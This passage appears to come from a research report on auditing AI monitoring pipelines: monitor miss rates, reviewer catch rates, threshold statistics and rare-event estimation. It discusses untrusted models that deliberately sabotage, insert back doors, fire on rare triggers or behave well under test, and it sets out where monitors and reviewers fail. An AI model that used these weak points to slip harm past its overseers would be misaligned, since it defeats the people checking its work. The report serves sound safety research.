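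Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. On the biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between them and a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to use one measurement for both models, but an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify doing so. On the mathematics questions the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen 2.5 when the two models were almost exactly level.

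Biology questions are very different from sabotage, and these judges were unusually poor, but the same mechanism would apply to a grader of harmful outputs. If a developer measured the 90% sensitivity on an older model, and the grader recognises only 45% of a newer model's subtler harmful outputs, the audit's estimate of 0.11% should be 0.22%. The developer can remeasure specificity on the new model's own traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless, but it again has to rely on the testers' outputs to measure sensitivity.

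### Reviewers who see almost no harm

Many estimates assume that the reviewer will recognise every harmful output the monitor flags. Under this assumption (r = 1), the slip rate in the worked example would be only 9.8%. Research on how people search for rare things suggests that the assumption is far too optimistic.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 result from Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and road scenes, and in simple searches for a letter.

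Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were detectable.

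The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study, and in the clinic only one of them read each case. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced the difference.

Harm is even rarer in the worked example, at about 0.05% of flagged outputs. The nearest data come from a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of Duke University analysed about 200 million trials from the game (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less at stake than a security team, and had seen the rarest items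 too seldom to learn them well. Forbidden items of some kind were also more common in the game than harmful outputs would be in a review queue.

The next table puts these rates into the formula, with c = 0.95 and m = 0.05.

| Source of the catch rate | r | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption that reviewers make no mistakes | 100% | 9.8% |
| Worked example | 90% | 18.8% |
| Radiologists, cancer in 50% of cases | 88% | 20.6% |
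| Radiologists, cancer in about 1% of cases | 70% | 36.8% |
| Game players, items under 0.15% | 27% | 75.6% |

The last figure should not be taken as a forecast, because reading code for several minutes with the monitor's score as a hint is a different task from glancing at a suitcase. But the spread is much larger than any change a better estimate of m is likely to produce. It also shows how misleading it would be to measure r in the easiest way, with a session where half of the items are harmful.

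### Why rare targets get missed

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other things. People seem to demand more evidence for something they do not expect. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices, so hiring experts would probably not remove it. The average may overstate the effect, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%.

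Studies also point to causes other than a shift in caution. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, interpret the mammography results of Evans and colleagues as evidence that rarity also made radiologists less able to tell cancers from normal tissue. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most of the misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Reviewers who have become too cautious need a lower threshold for raising an alarm, but those whose minds wander may need shorter shifts.

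Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a larger effect on misses in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn whether the outputs they cleared were harmful, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how many rare targets these reviewers would miss.

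### Workload and trust in AI-written work

A long agent job may take an hour to review. Even at ten minutes per output, reviewing 10,000 flagged outputs a month takes about 1,670 hours, which is the full working time of ten people. If the developer employs only five reviewers, they have five minutes per output, and a catch rate measured without time pressure will probably be too high.

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for independent evidence. They may trust the untrusted model's work because it is usually good, and they may rely on the monitor's score instead of their own judgment, approving anything that scores just above the threshold.

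In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly broken, or silently defective in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defects or misread evidence that did expose them. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person described checking the system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

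A deliberately harmful output would presumably resemble a silent defect, so a reviewer's confidence and the time they spend on an output are poor substitutes for measuring what they catch.

Other studies of AI-written work had similar results. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 programming sessions with AI assistants and found that only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw at once that any user could edit another user's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether there were further concerns. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people checking a computer-using agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large consequences.

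None of this gives a value for r. The 12 programmers were trying to finish a task, and a reviewer whose only job is to look for harm should do better than two in 14. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes much of the research on human oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Estimating r requires measuring how the reviewers who will do the work perform on the queue they will face.

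### Planting known harmful outputs

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that many countries require airports to use software that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener reports it, the software reveals that the threat was not real. Supervisors use the results to find screeners who need more training. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit radiologists in much the same way.

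For a monitoring system, the developer would take harmful outputs that the monitor has flagged, mix them into the regular review queue, and count how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognise 90 out of 100, r is about 0.90, with a typical random error of 0.03. The planted outputs must be unable to do damage if a reviewer clears them. They must also be labelled correctly, because a reviewer who rightly cleared a harmless output labelled as harmful would be recorded as making a mistake.

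Planting harmful outputs can distort r by making them less rare. Adding 100 to a month's 10,000 outputs raises the harmful share from about 0.05% to about 1%. This may make reviewers more alert, in which case the measured r will be too high for any month without planting. Planting only five a month would still double the share, and it would take 20 months to reach 100. A practical solution is for the developer to keep planting for as long as it uses the estimate. The extra alertness is then part of the system's normal operation, so the estimate can include it.

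Experiments suggest that planting targets improves detection, within limits. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. The students detected more of the real targets when the experimenters scattered 50 planted ones among the 250 ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two possible letters, planting raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The improvement seems to come from people believing that targets are more common, and false alarms barely increased.

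Chen and Howe got a less favourable result. They planted enough targets to raise the share of displays containing one from 4% to 44%, and told participants about it. With images resembling tumours, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling targets from non-targets than pairs of people reading without planted items. For a hospital, more false alarms mean more healthy patients called back. A developer may accept more wrongly stopped outputs in exchange for a higher catch rate, but it should measure both.

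Measuring how well reviewers catch harmful outputs requires planting harmless ones too. In the mammography study, radiologists in the clinic wrongly reported 20% of the planted normal cases. A reviewer who stopped one output in five at random would "catch" 20% of the harmful ones without recognising any of them. Reviewers may also reject a harmful change because it is badly written. The developer should therefore ask reviewers to say what is wrong with each output they reject, and count a catch only when they identify the harm. The radiologists similarly had to mark where the lesion was.

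Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted items. Evans and colleagues gave each case a fictitious name and identity number and a plausible history, and no radiologist reported noticing that a planted case was out of place. Reviewers could easily recognise testers' outputs by a standard file name or a user with no earlier jobs. The developer can ask reviewers afterwards which items they think were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the measured r is probably too high.

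Which items a developer plants matters as much as how many. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A developer that plants only code with back doors will learn little about how often its reviewers notice falsified test results, and may not improve their ability to notice them.

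## Random error, thresholds and rare events

Even if every label is correct, the 5% miss rate depends on only ten misses, so its random error is large. The threshold is also an estimate. The rarest kinds of harm will not appear in a test of this size.

### The interval around ten misses

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 10 misses in 200 outputs, the exact interval is 2.4% to 9.0%. A test would produce ten or more misses only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 2.4%, and ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 9.0%. With c = 0.95 and r = 0.90, the two ends of the interval give slip rates of 16.6% and 22.2%.

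The reviewer catch rate also adds random error. In the test, the monitor and the reviewers together stopped 171 of the 200 outputs, a share with an exact interval of 79.9% to 90.1%. Multiplying this interval by c and subtracting from 1 gives a slip rate between 14.4% and 24.1%, so a developer who reports only "18.8%" implies far more precision than the test can provide.

Researchers who publish error bars for AI tests mostly use a quicker method. They take the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error, here 1.5 percentage points. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples scatter around the true value in a bell curve. Ten misses are too few for that to work well, as a comparison of four methods shows:

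| Method | 10 misses in 200 | No misses in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2.0% to 8.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 2.4% to 9.0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Wilson | 2.7% to 9.0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 2.8% to 9.0% | 0.01% to 1.8% |

Both ends of the normal interval are too low. When the monitor misses nothing, the interval has no width, even though 200 successes don't prove that the monitor never fails.

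In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions per test, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

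Most of the 2.5-point shortfall comes from intervals that understate the miss rate, which is the worse direction of error for a monitor. If the true miss rate is 5% and the test has 200 outputs, the normal interval lies entirely below the true rate 6.2% of the time and entirely above it 1.2% of the time. For a safety claim, the slightly wide exact interval seems a sensible choice, since its error is small and pessimistic. A developer who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of error at that end, which gives a limit of 8.3%.

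If the monitor misses none of n outputs, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate m is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it holds because the chance of seeing no misses, (1 − m)ⁿ, drops to 5% when m is roughly 3/n. So 200 outputs without a miss are still compatible with a true miss rate of 1.5%. Supporting a claim that m is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without a miss, which is about 18 months of work for one person if each output takes an hour to write. If the monitor misses one output, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

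### Outputs from the same task

All these intervals assume that the 200 outputs are independent. Suppose instead that the testers chose 20 tasks and wrote ten harmful outputs for each. If the monitor misunderstands the code in one task, it will probably miss several of that task's ten outputs. Let k be the number of outputs per task and ρ the correlation between results within a task. The variance of the measured rate then grows by a factor of

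1 + (k − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

for a correlation of 0.3. The 200 outputs carry as much information as 200/3.7, or about 54, independent ones. The standard error doubles to about 3 percentage points, and the interval for the miss rate widens to roughly 1% to 15%. The slip rate could then be anywhere from about 15% to 27%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual correction for this, the clustered standard error, from the social sciences to tests of language models. It can be calculated without knowing ρ. Let sᵢ be 1 if the monitor missed output i and 0 if it caught it, and let s̄ be the average. Then

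SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different outputs from the same task. When misses bunch together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same school mathematics problems in many languages, it was 1.88 times as large, but on another reading test only 1.10 times. A developer therefore can't guess the size of the effect and has to calculate it.

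Generating more outputs for the same tasks hardly helps. Even with 1,000 outputs for each of the 20 tasks, the test would provide only as much information as 67 independent outputs. Using one output for each of 200 tasks is much better.

The clustered formula is a large-sample approximation, and twenty tasks are few enough for its error to matter. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow when samples were small, and only a Bayesian model that let difficulty vary between tasks had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

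The developer also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Outputs by the same tester may succeed or fail together even when the tasks differ, because people reuse their ideas. If four testers wrote 50 outputs each, a correlation of 0.1 within each tester's work would reduce the 200 outputs to the equivalent of 34 independent ones.

The monitor may also add random error by giving the same output a different score each time. Scoring every test output several times reduces this error, but not the error that comes from having only 200 outputs. Miller warns against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Lowering it can also change the average result, so the test would no longer describe the monitor that the developer deploys.

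### A threshold that rests on five outputs

The developer set the threshold at the suspicion score that 1% of ordinary traffic exceeds. Suppose it estimated this score from 500 outputs that people had checked and found harmless. The threshold is then the fifth-highest score among them, so it depends on about five outputs. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%.

In a month with a million outputs, that means between 3,000 and 20,000 flags for reviewers who have time for 10,000. With 3,000 flags, the reviewers are idle much of the time, and a lower threshold would have caught more harmful outputs. With 20,000, half the flags go unread. If reviewers choose flags at random, the effective catch rate falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and the slip rate rises to 59.4%. If they start from the highest score and work down, the effect is the same as raising the threshold.

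An unlucky threshold does not by itself bias the miss rate, because the developer scored the 200 harmful outputs against that same threshold. But the quoted miss rate becomes biased if the developer later moves the threshold to fit the audit budget and still quotes 5%. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the flags from 20,000 to 10,000 but lets through 16 of the 200 outputs instead of 10. The miss rate is then 8% and the slip rate 21.3%. The developer can check this in minutes by comparing the stored scores with the new threshold.

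Statisticians have studied this problem as Neyman–Pearson classification, which keeps one kind of error below a limit with high probability while minimizing the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows by simulation that setting the threshold so that the false-alarm rate in the sample equals the limit does not reliably keep the true rate below it. With 500 outputs and a limit of 1%, the true rate exceeds the limit about 44% of the time.

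Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out a remedy that Tong and colleagues had published in 2018. The developer sorts the n harmless scores from lowest to highest. If it uses the k-th score as the threshold, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the limit α is at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer takes the lowest k for which v(k) is acceptably small. With 500 outputs, a limit of 1% and a 10% tolerance for exceeding it, the threshold has to be the second-highest score. The average false-alarm rate would be only 0.4%, so the audit budget is safe, but the monitor will miss more harmful outputs. The method also has a minimum sample size because, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains, if the highest score cannot provide the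 guarantee, no lower score can. In this example the minimum is 230 outputs.

A larger sample is usually a better solution. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the developer can use it to estimate the false-alarm rate without having people check it first. With 50,000 outputs, the range for the true rate narrows to between 0.91% and 1.09%.

### A threshold chosen on the test outputs

A developer who sees the scores of the harmful test outputs before fixing the threshold can make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose four of the ten missed outputs scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly catches all four, adds few false alarms and brings the measured miss rate down to 3%. But those four scores fell so close together partly by chance. In 200 new outputs, the same change might catch only one more, and the true miss rate would be nearer 4.5%.

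*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this error for a medical questionnaire that flags possible depression above a certain score. Choosing the best cut-off for each sample overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Sensitivity corresponds to 1 − m, so a 6.4-point error would be larger than the whole miss rate in the worked example. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 in the smaller samples, while the best cut-off for the whole population was 8. When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average estimates matched those for the whole population.

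The same thing happens when a developer tries several sets of instructions for the monitor and keeps the best. If 20 versions all have a true miss rate of 5% and miss outputs independently, the best will on average miss only 4.7 of 200 harmful outputs, or 2.4%. This makes the estimated miss rate too low, the opposite of the error from reporting the testers' most successful approach. In practice the versions would tend to miss the same outputs, which makes the effect smaller. The developer can avoid the error by tuning the monitor and its threshold on one set of harmful outputs and measuring the miss rate on another set that nobody has used before.

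### Drift

A threshold may become unsuitable when the scores of harmless outputs shift. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A new coding tool then makes ordinary work look a little stranger and raises all harmless scores by 0.3 standard deviations. The false-alarm rate rises to 2.1%, and the reviewers receive 21,000 flags a month. If the scores had fallen by the same amount, the reviewers would receive about 4,300.

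The natural response to too many flags is to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is back at 1%. The effect on the miss rate depends on the harmful outputs' scores, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure. If those scores rose along with the others, the miss rate is still 5%. If they stayed where they were and have the same spread, the miss rate is now 8.9% and the slip rate 22.1%.

Changes in the false-alarm rate are easy to notice because nearly every flag is a false alarm. At 250,000 outputs a week, the developer expects 2,500 flags with a random error of about 50, so even a 10% change stands out. No comparable count exists for the miss rate, so the developer has to run a new test, with harmful outputs inserted into recent jobs, whenever the traffic or the monitor changes noticeably. Rescoring the old 200 outputs will reveal changes in the monitor, but not changes in the traffic.

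### Events too rare to appear in a test

A few hundred outputs are enough for a rough estimate of a 5% miss rate, but the rate at which the untrusted model attempts harm may be thousands of times lower. In the worked example it is five in a million, so a test of 5,000 ordinary outputs would very probably contain no attempts. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.06%, or 600 attempts a month. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general: they are used so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

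Before checking how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use, Williams and colleagues worked out the lowest rate at which their audit could be expected to notice a new kind of misbehaviour. They had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that the audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a total error chance of 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each kind. The smallest detectable rate θ is then the solution of

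Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = 0.05/10, summed over k from 0 to 9

The left side is the chance that a behaviour with rate θ occurs fewer than ten times in N conversations. It equals 0.5% when the expected number of occurrences is 20, so θ is 20/700,000, or one in 35,000 (0.00286%).

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the team had predicted. But one in 35,000 is not very rare for a widely used model. At that rate, a month with a million outputs could include about 29 occurrences of each undetected kind. The five attempts a month in the worked example would produce an average of 3.5 occurrences in a sample of 700,000, and the sample would contain ten or more only about 0.3% of the time.

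The calculation also assumes perfect recall, meaning that the audit detects every kind of behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin, because the team could point to only one success, calculator hacking, which was fairly common and would have been found by the audit in an earlier model. If an audit detects only a tenth of the occurrences and ten detections are still needed to identify a pattern, the smallest detectable rate becomes one in 3,500. For harm that a model deliberately hides, the share detected could be close to zero, in which case an audit that finds nothing puts no useful upper limit on how often the harm occurs.

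Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rates that are too low to measure by counting failures. All of them need information beyond that count.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer nine hundred times may get a harmful one on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt its elicitation probability. Even a test without a single failure can contain information about these probabilities, and the team uses it to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger set:

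1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, take the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high, and fit a straight line to these ten points. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the line will be nearly straight for many kinds of data.
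4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

Suppose that the riskiest 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found nothing wrong.

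Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error of the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. The team also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. That is closer to what a developer of a monitoring system wants to know, though a choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what a model would do on a real job.

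The method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same source. The largest deployments in the study were only a thousand times the size of the test. The method also makes a more basic assumption, that the riskiest test prompts resemble the prompts that lead to harm in deployment, and this may fail when the harm is deliberate. For example, a model might sabotage its work only when it finds a certain kind of password, which happens in one job in a million. A test of 1,000 jobs has a 0.1% chance of including such a job. If the test doesn't include one, the ten highest scores come from ordinary lapses, and the forecast is the same as for a model that never sabotages anything.

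### Sampling from a more harmful version

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They first collect harmful and harmless examples and calculate the average difference between the model's internal activity on the two sets. Adding this difference back while the model writes produces an unsafe version of it. They sample k answers from the unsafe version and have a judge model decide which are harmful. The estimate for the original model is

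(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version one time in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful. If each harmful answer has a weight of about 1/1,000, the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

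In tests on five small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting for the same accuracy. Sampling one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. The lowest estimates are uncertain because the team checked its method against 10,000 direct samples, too few to measure rates far below one in 10,000 reliably.

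The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own models but outside testers usually lack. It also requires the judge to recognise harm and the unsafe version to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original might give. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind the unsafe version almost never produces, 500 samples will probably contain none of that kind, and the estimate will be half the true value without any sign of the error in the data. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They add that long outputs make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token and small differences accumulate. An agent can produce many thousands of tokens in one job.

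Yang and colleagues also point out that collecting examples of the harmful behaviour can itself be a rare-event problem. Their method needs no such examples. It adjusts the model's weights step by step to make the event more likely, using a signal that rises with the event's probability, and limits how far the adjusted model strays from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, such as the appearance of certain words, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for such events were within about a factor of 16 of the true value. Both models in the study, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, are tiny by current standards.

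Both methods hold the prompt fixed and measure how the answers vary. If a model sabotages work only when a particular opportunity arises, the opportunity is the rare event. A developer could estimate the chance of sabotage on each of 1,000 ordinary jobs to nine decimal places and still learn nothing about the job that presents that opportunity. Even if the developer tested the right job, a model pushed towards harmful answers in general might not reproduce the specific plan that the original model would follow, which would also make the estimate too low.

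### Splitting a rare event into stages

Few people run a marathon in under three hours, but a fair share of those who can run one in three and a half might manage it. Splitting uses the same idea, replacing one very small probability with a product of larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to answers that run on far too long. They generate 1,000 random prompts, record the length of each answer, and keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. Small random changes to these produce 900 new prompts, and any change that makes the answer shorter than the current cut-off is rejected in favour of the prompt it came from. The longest tenth of this new set becomes the starting point for the next stage, until enough answers reach the target length. The estimate is

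0.1ᵐ⁻¹ × (share of the last set that reaches the target)

where m here stands for the number of stages, not the miss rate.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and the target was 6,000. In the last set, 23.3% of the answers reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This estimate required 3,700 answers, while the same number of independent prompts would on average have produced fewer than one answer that reached the target.

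Across the models, the method needed between 200 and 3,700 answers per estimate. In the four cases where the team compared its results with direct sampling, the averages agreed within the margin of error. The team did not check much lower probabilities. Changing how the random prompts were generated could also alter an estimate by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that the figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but should not be read as rates in deployment.

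Splitting only works if there is a score that increases gradually on the way to the event. Length is such a score, since an answer of 2,000 tokens is closer to 6,000 than one of 500, but it is hard to say what makes one harmless program closer to sabotage than another. A model that decides to insert a back door may go from good work to a serious attack in one step. Yang and colleagues give a similar example of an agent whose commands together delete important data, where the outcome alone cannot guide the search until the deletion happens. A developer could have a grader rate how suspicious each output looks, but the method would then favour outputs that look bad, which a careful saboteur would avoid producing.

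Such methods can also wrongly give an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate how often very small models produce a given word, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest words, so its estimate was zero, the largest possible underestimate. Another method tended to overestimate, and it did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the model's internal activity, did better in most cases when both kinds of error counted about equally.

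### Estimating without finding an example

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the same difficulty. If a model behaves catastrophically only under very rare conditions, even billions of samples may not contain a case, and a deceptive model may avoid such behaviour whenever its input looks like a test. But the article also argues that a deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so it would be more likely than a harmless model to do harm in a test, even if both probabilities were far too small to measure by sampling. An estimate could therefore tell the two models apart without being accurate.

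Alignment Research Center proposes calculating the probability of a catastrophic action from the structure of the network, without having to find an example. Suppose that such an action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active in 1% of cases. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. In a real model they would probably not be independent, and a model acting on a plan would activate many of them together, so the calculation would have to account for those dependencies. Alignment Research Center reports that its methods have not yet done better than importance sampling. The methods also need a reliable detector of catastrophic actions, which it says nobody yet knows how to build.

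## When the model, the monitor and the reviewer fail together

The formula s = 1 − c(1 − m)r holds even when coverage, monitor and reviewers do not fail independently, as long as each rate is calculated only from the harmful outputs that reach that stage. This is because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Measured this way, the reviewer catch rate already reflects any tendency of the monitor and the reviewers to miss the same outputs.

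Rates from separate tests do not have this property. Suppose the developer tests its reviewers on all 200 of the testers' outputs, including the ten that the monitor misses. The reviewers recognise 171 of the 190 flagged outputs but only five of the other ten, for a total of 176 out of 200, or 88%. With c = 0.95, m = 0.05 and r = 0.88, the formula gives a slip rate of 20.6%, but the correct figure is 18.8%. The formula overestimates the slip rate because most of the outputs that the reviewers find hardest never reach them. It underestimates the rate if the reviewers' test is easier than their queue. For example, if they recognise 97% of a set of blatant examples, the formula gives 12.5%.

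### Two checkers that miss the same outputs

Shared failures do more damage where a second checker is supposed to catch what the first one missed. Suppose the developer has the grader from the audit of unflagged outputs read everything that the monitor does not flag, and sends whatever it finds to the reviewers. The grader misses 10% of harmful outputs and the monitor misses 5%. A harmful output now gets past both only if both miss it. For two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

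p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the two checkers miss independently. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between their misses, and the square root is the product of the standard deviations of two yes-or-no variables, one for whether each checker misses. Whatever the correlation, the joint miss rate is at least max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and at most min(p₁, p₂), because any output that both checkers miss is also one that the better checker misses.

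*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same two rates as an illustration. If the checkers' errors were independent, 0.5% of harmful outputs would get past both checkers, but the true figure could be as high as 5% without any change in either checker's accuracy. The next table applies this to the worked example. Its last column assumes that reviewers still recognise 90% of what they receive, which is generous for outputs that the monitor found hard.

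| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the monitor's misses that the grader finds | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 14.9% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% | 16.4% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% | 16.9% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% | 18.8% |

A second checker also adds false alarms, so the developer may have to raise both checkers' thresholds to stay within the audit budget. Each checker would then miss more harmful outputs.

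Two checkers can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common. Suppose one harmful output in ten is hard to recognise. The grader misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest, while the monitor misses 32% and 2%, so overall they miss 10% and 5%. Even if they judge each output independently, they will both miss 1.85% of harmful outputs, nearly four times the 0.5% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is about 0.21, and all of it comes from differences in how hard the outputs are to recognise.

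### Evidence that language models share errors

Language models also have a lot in common, including much of their training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

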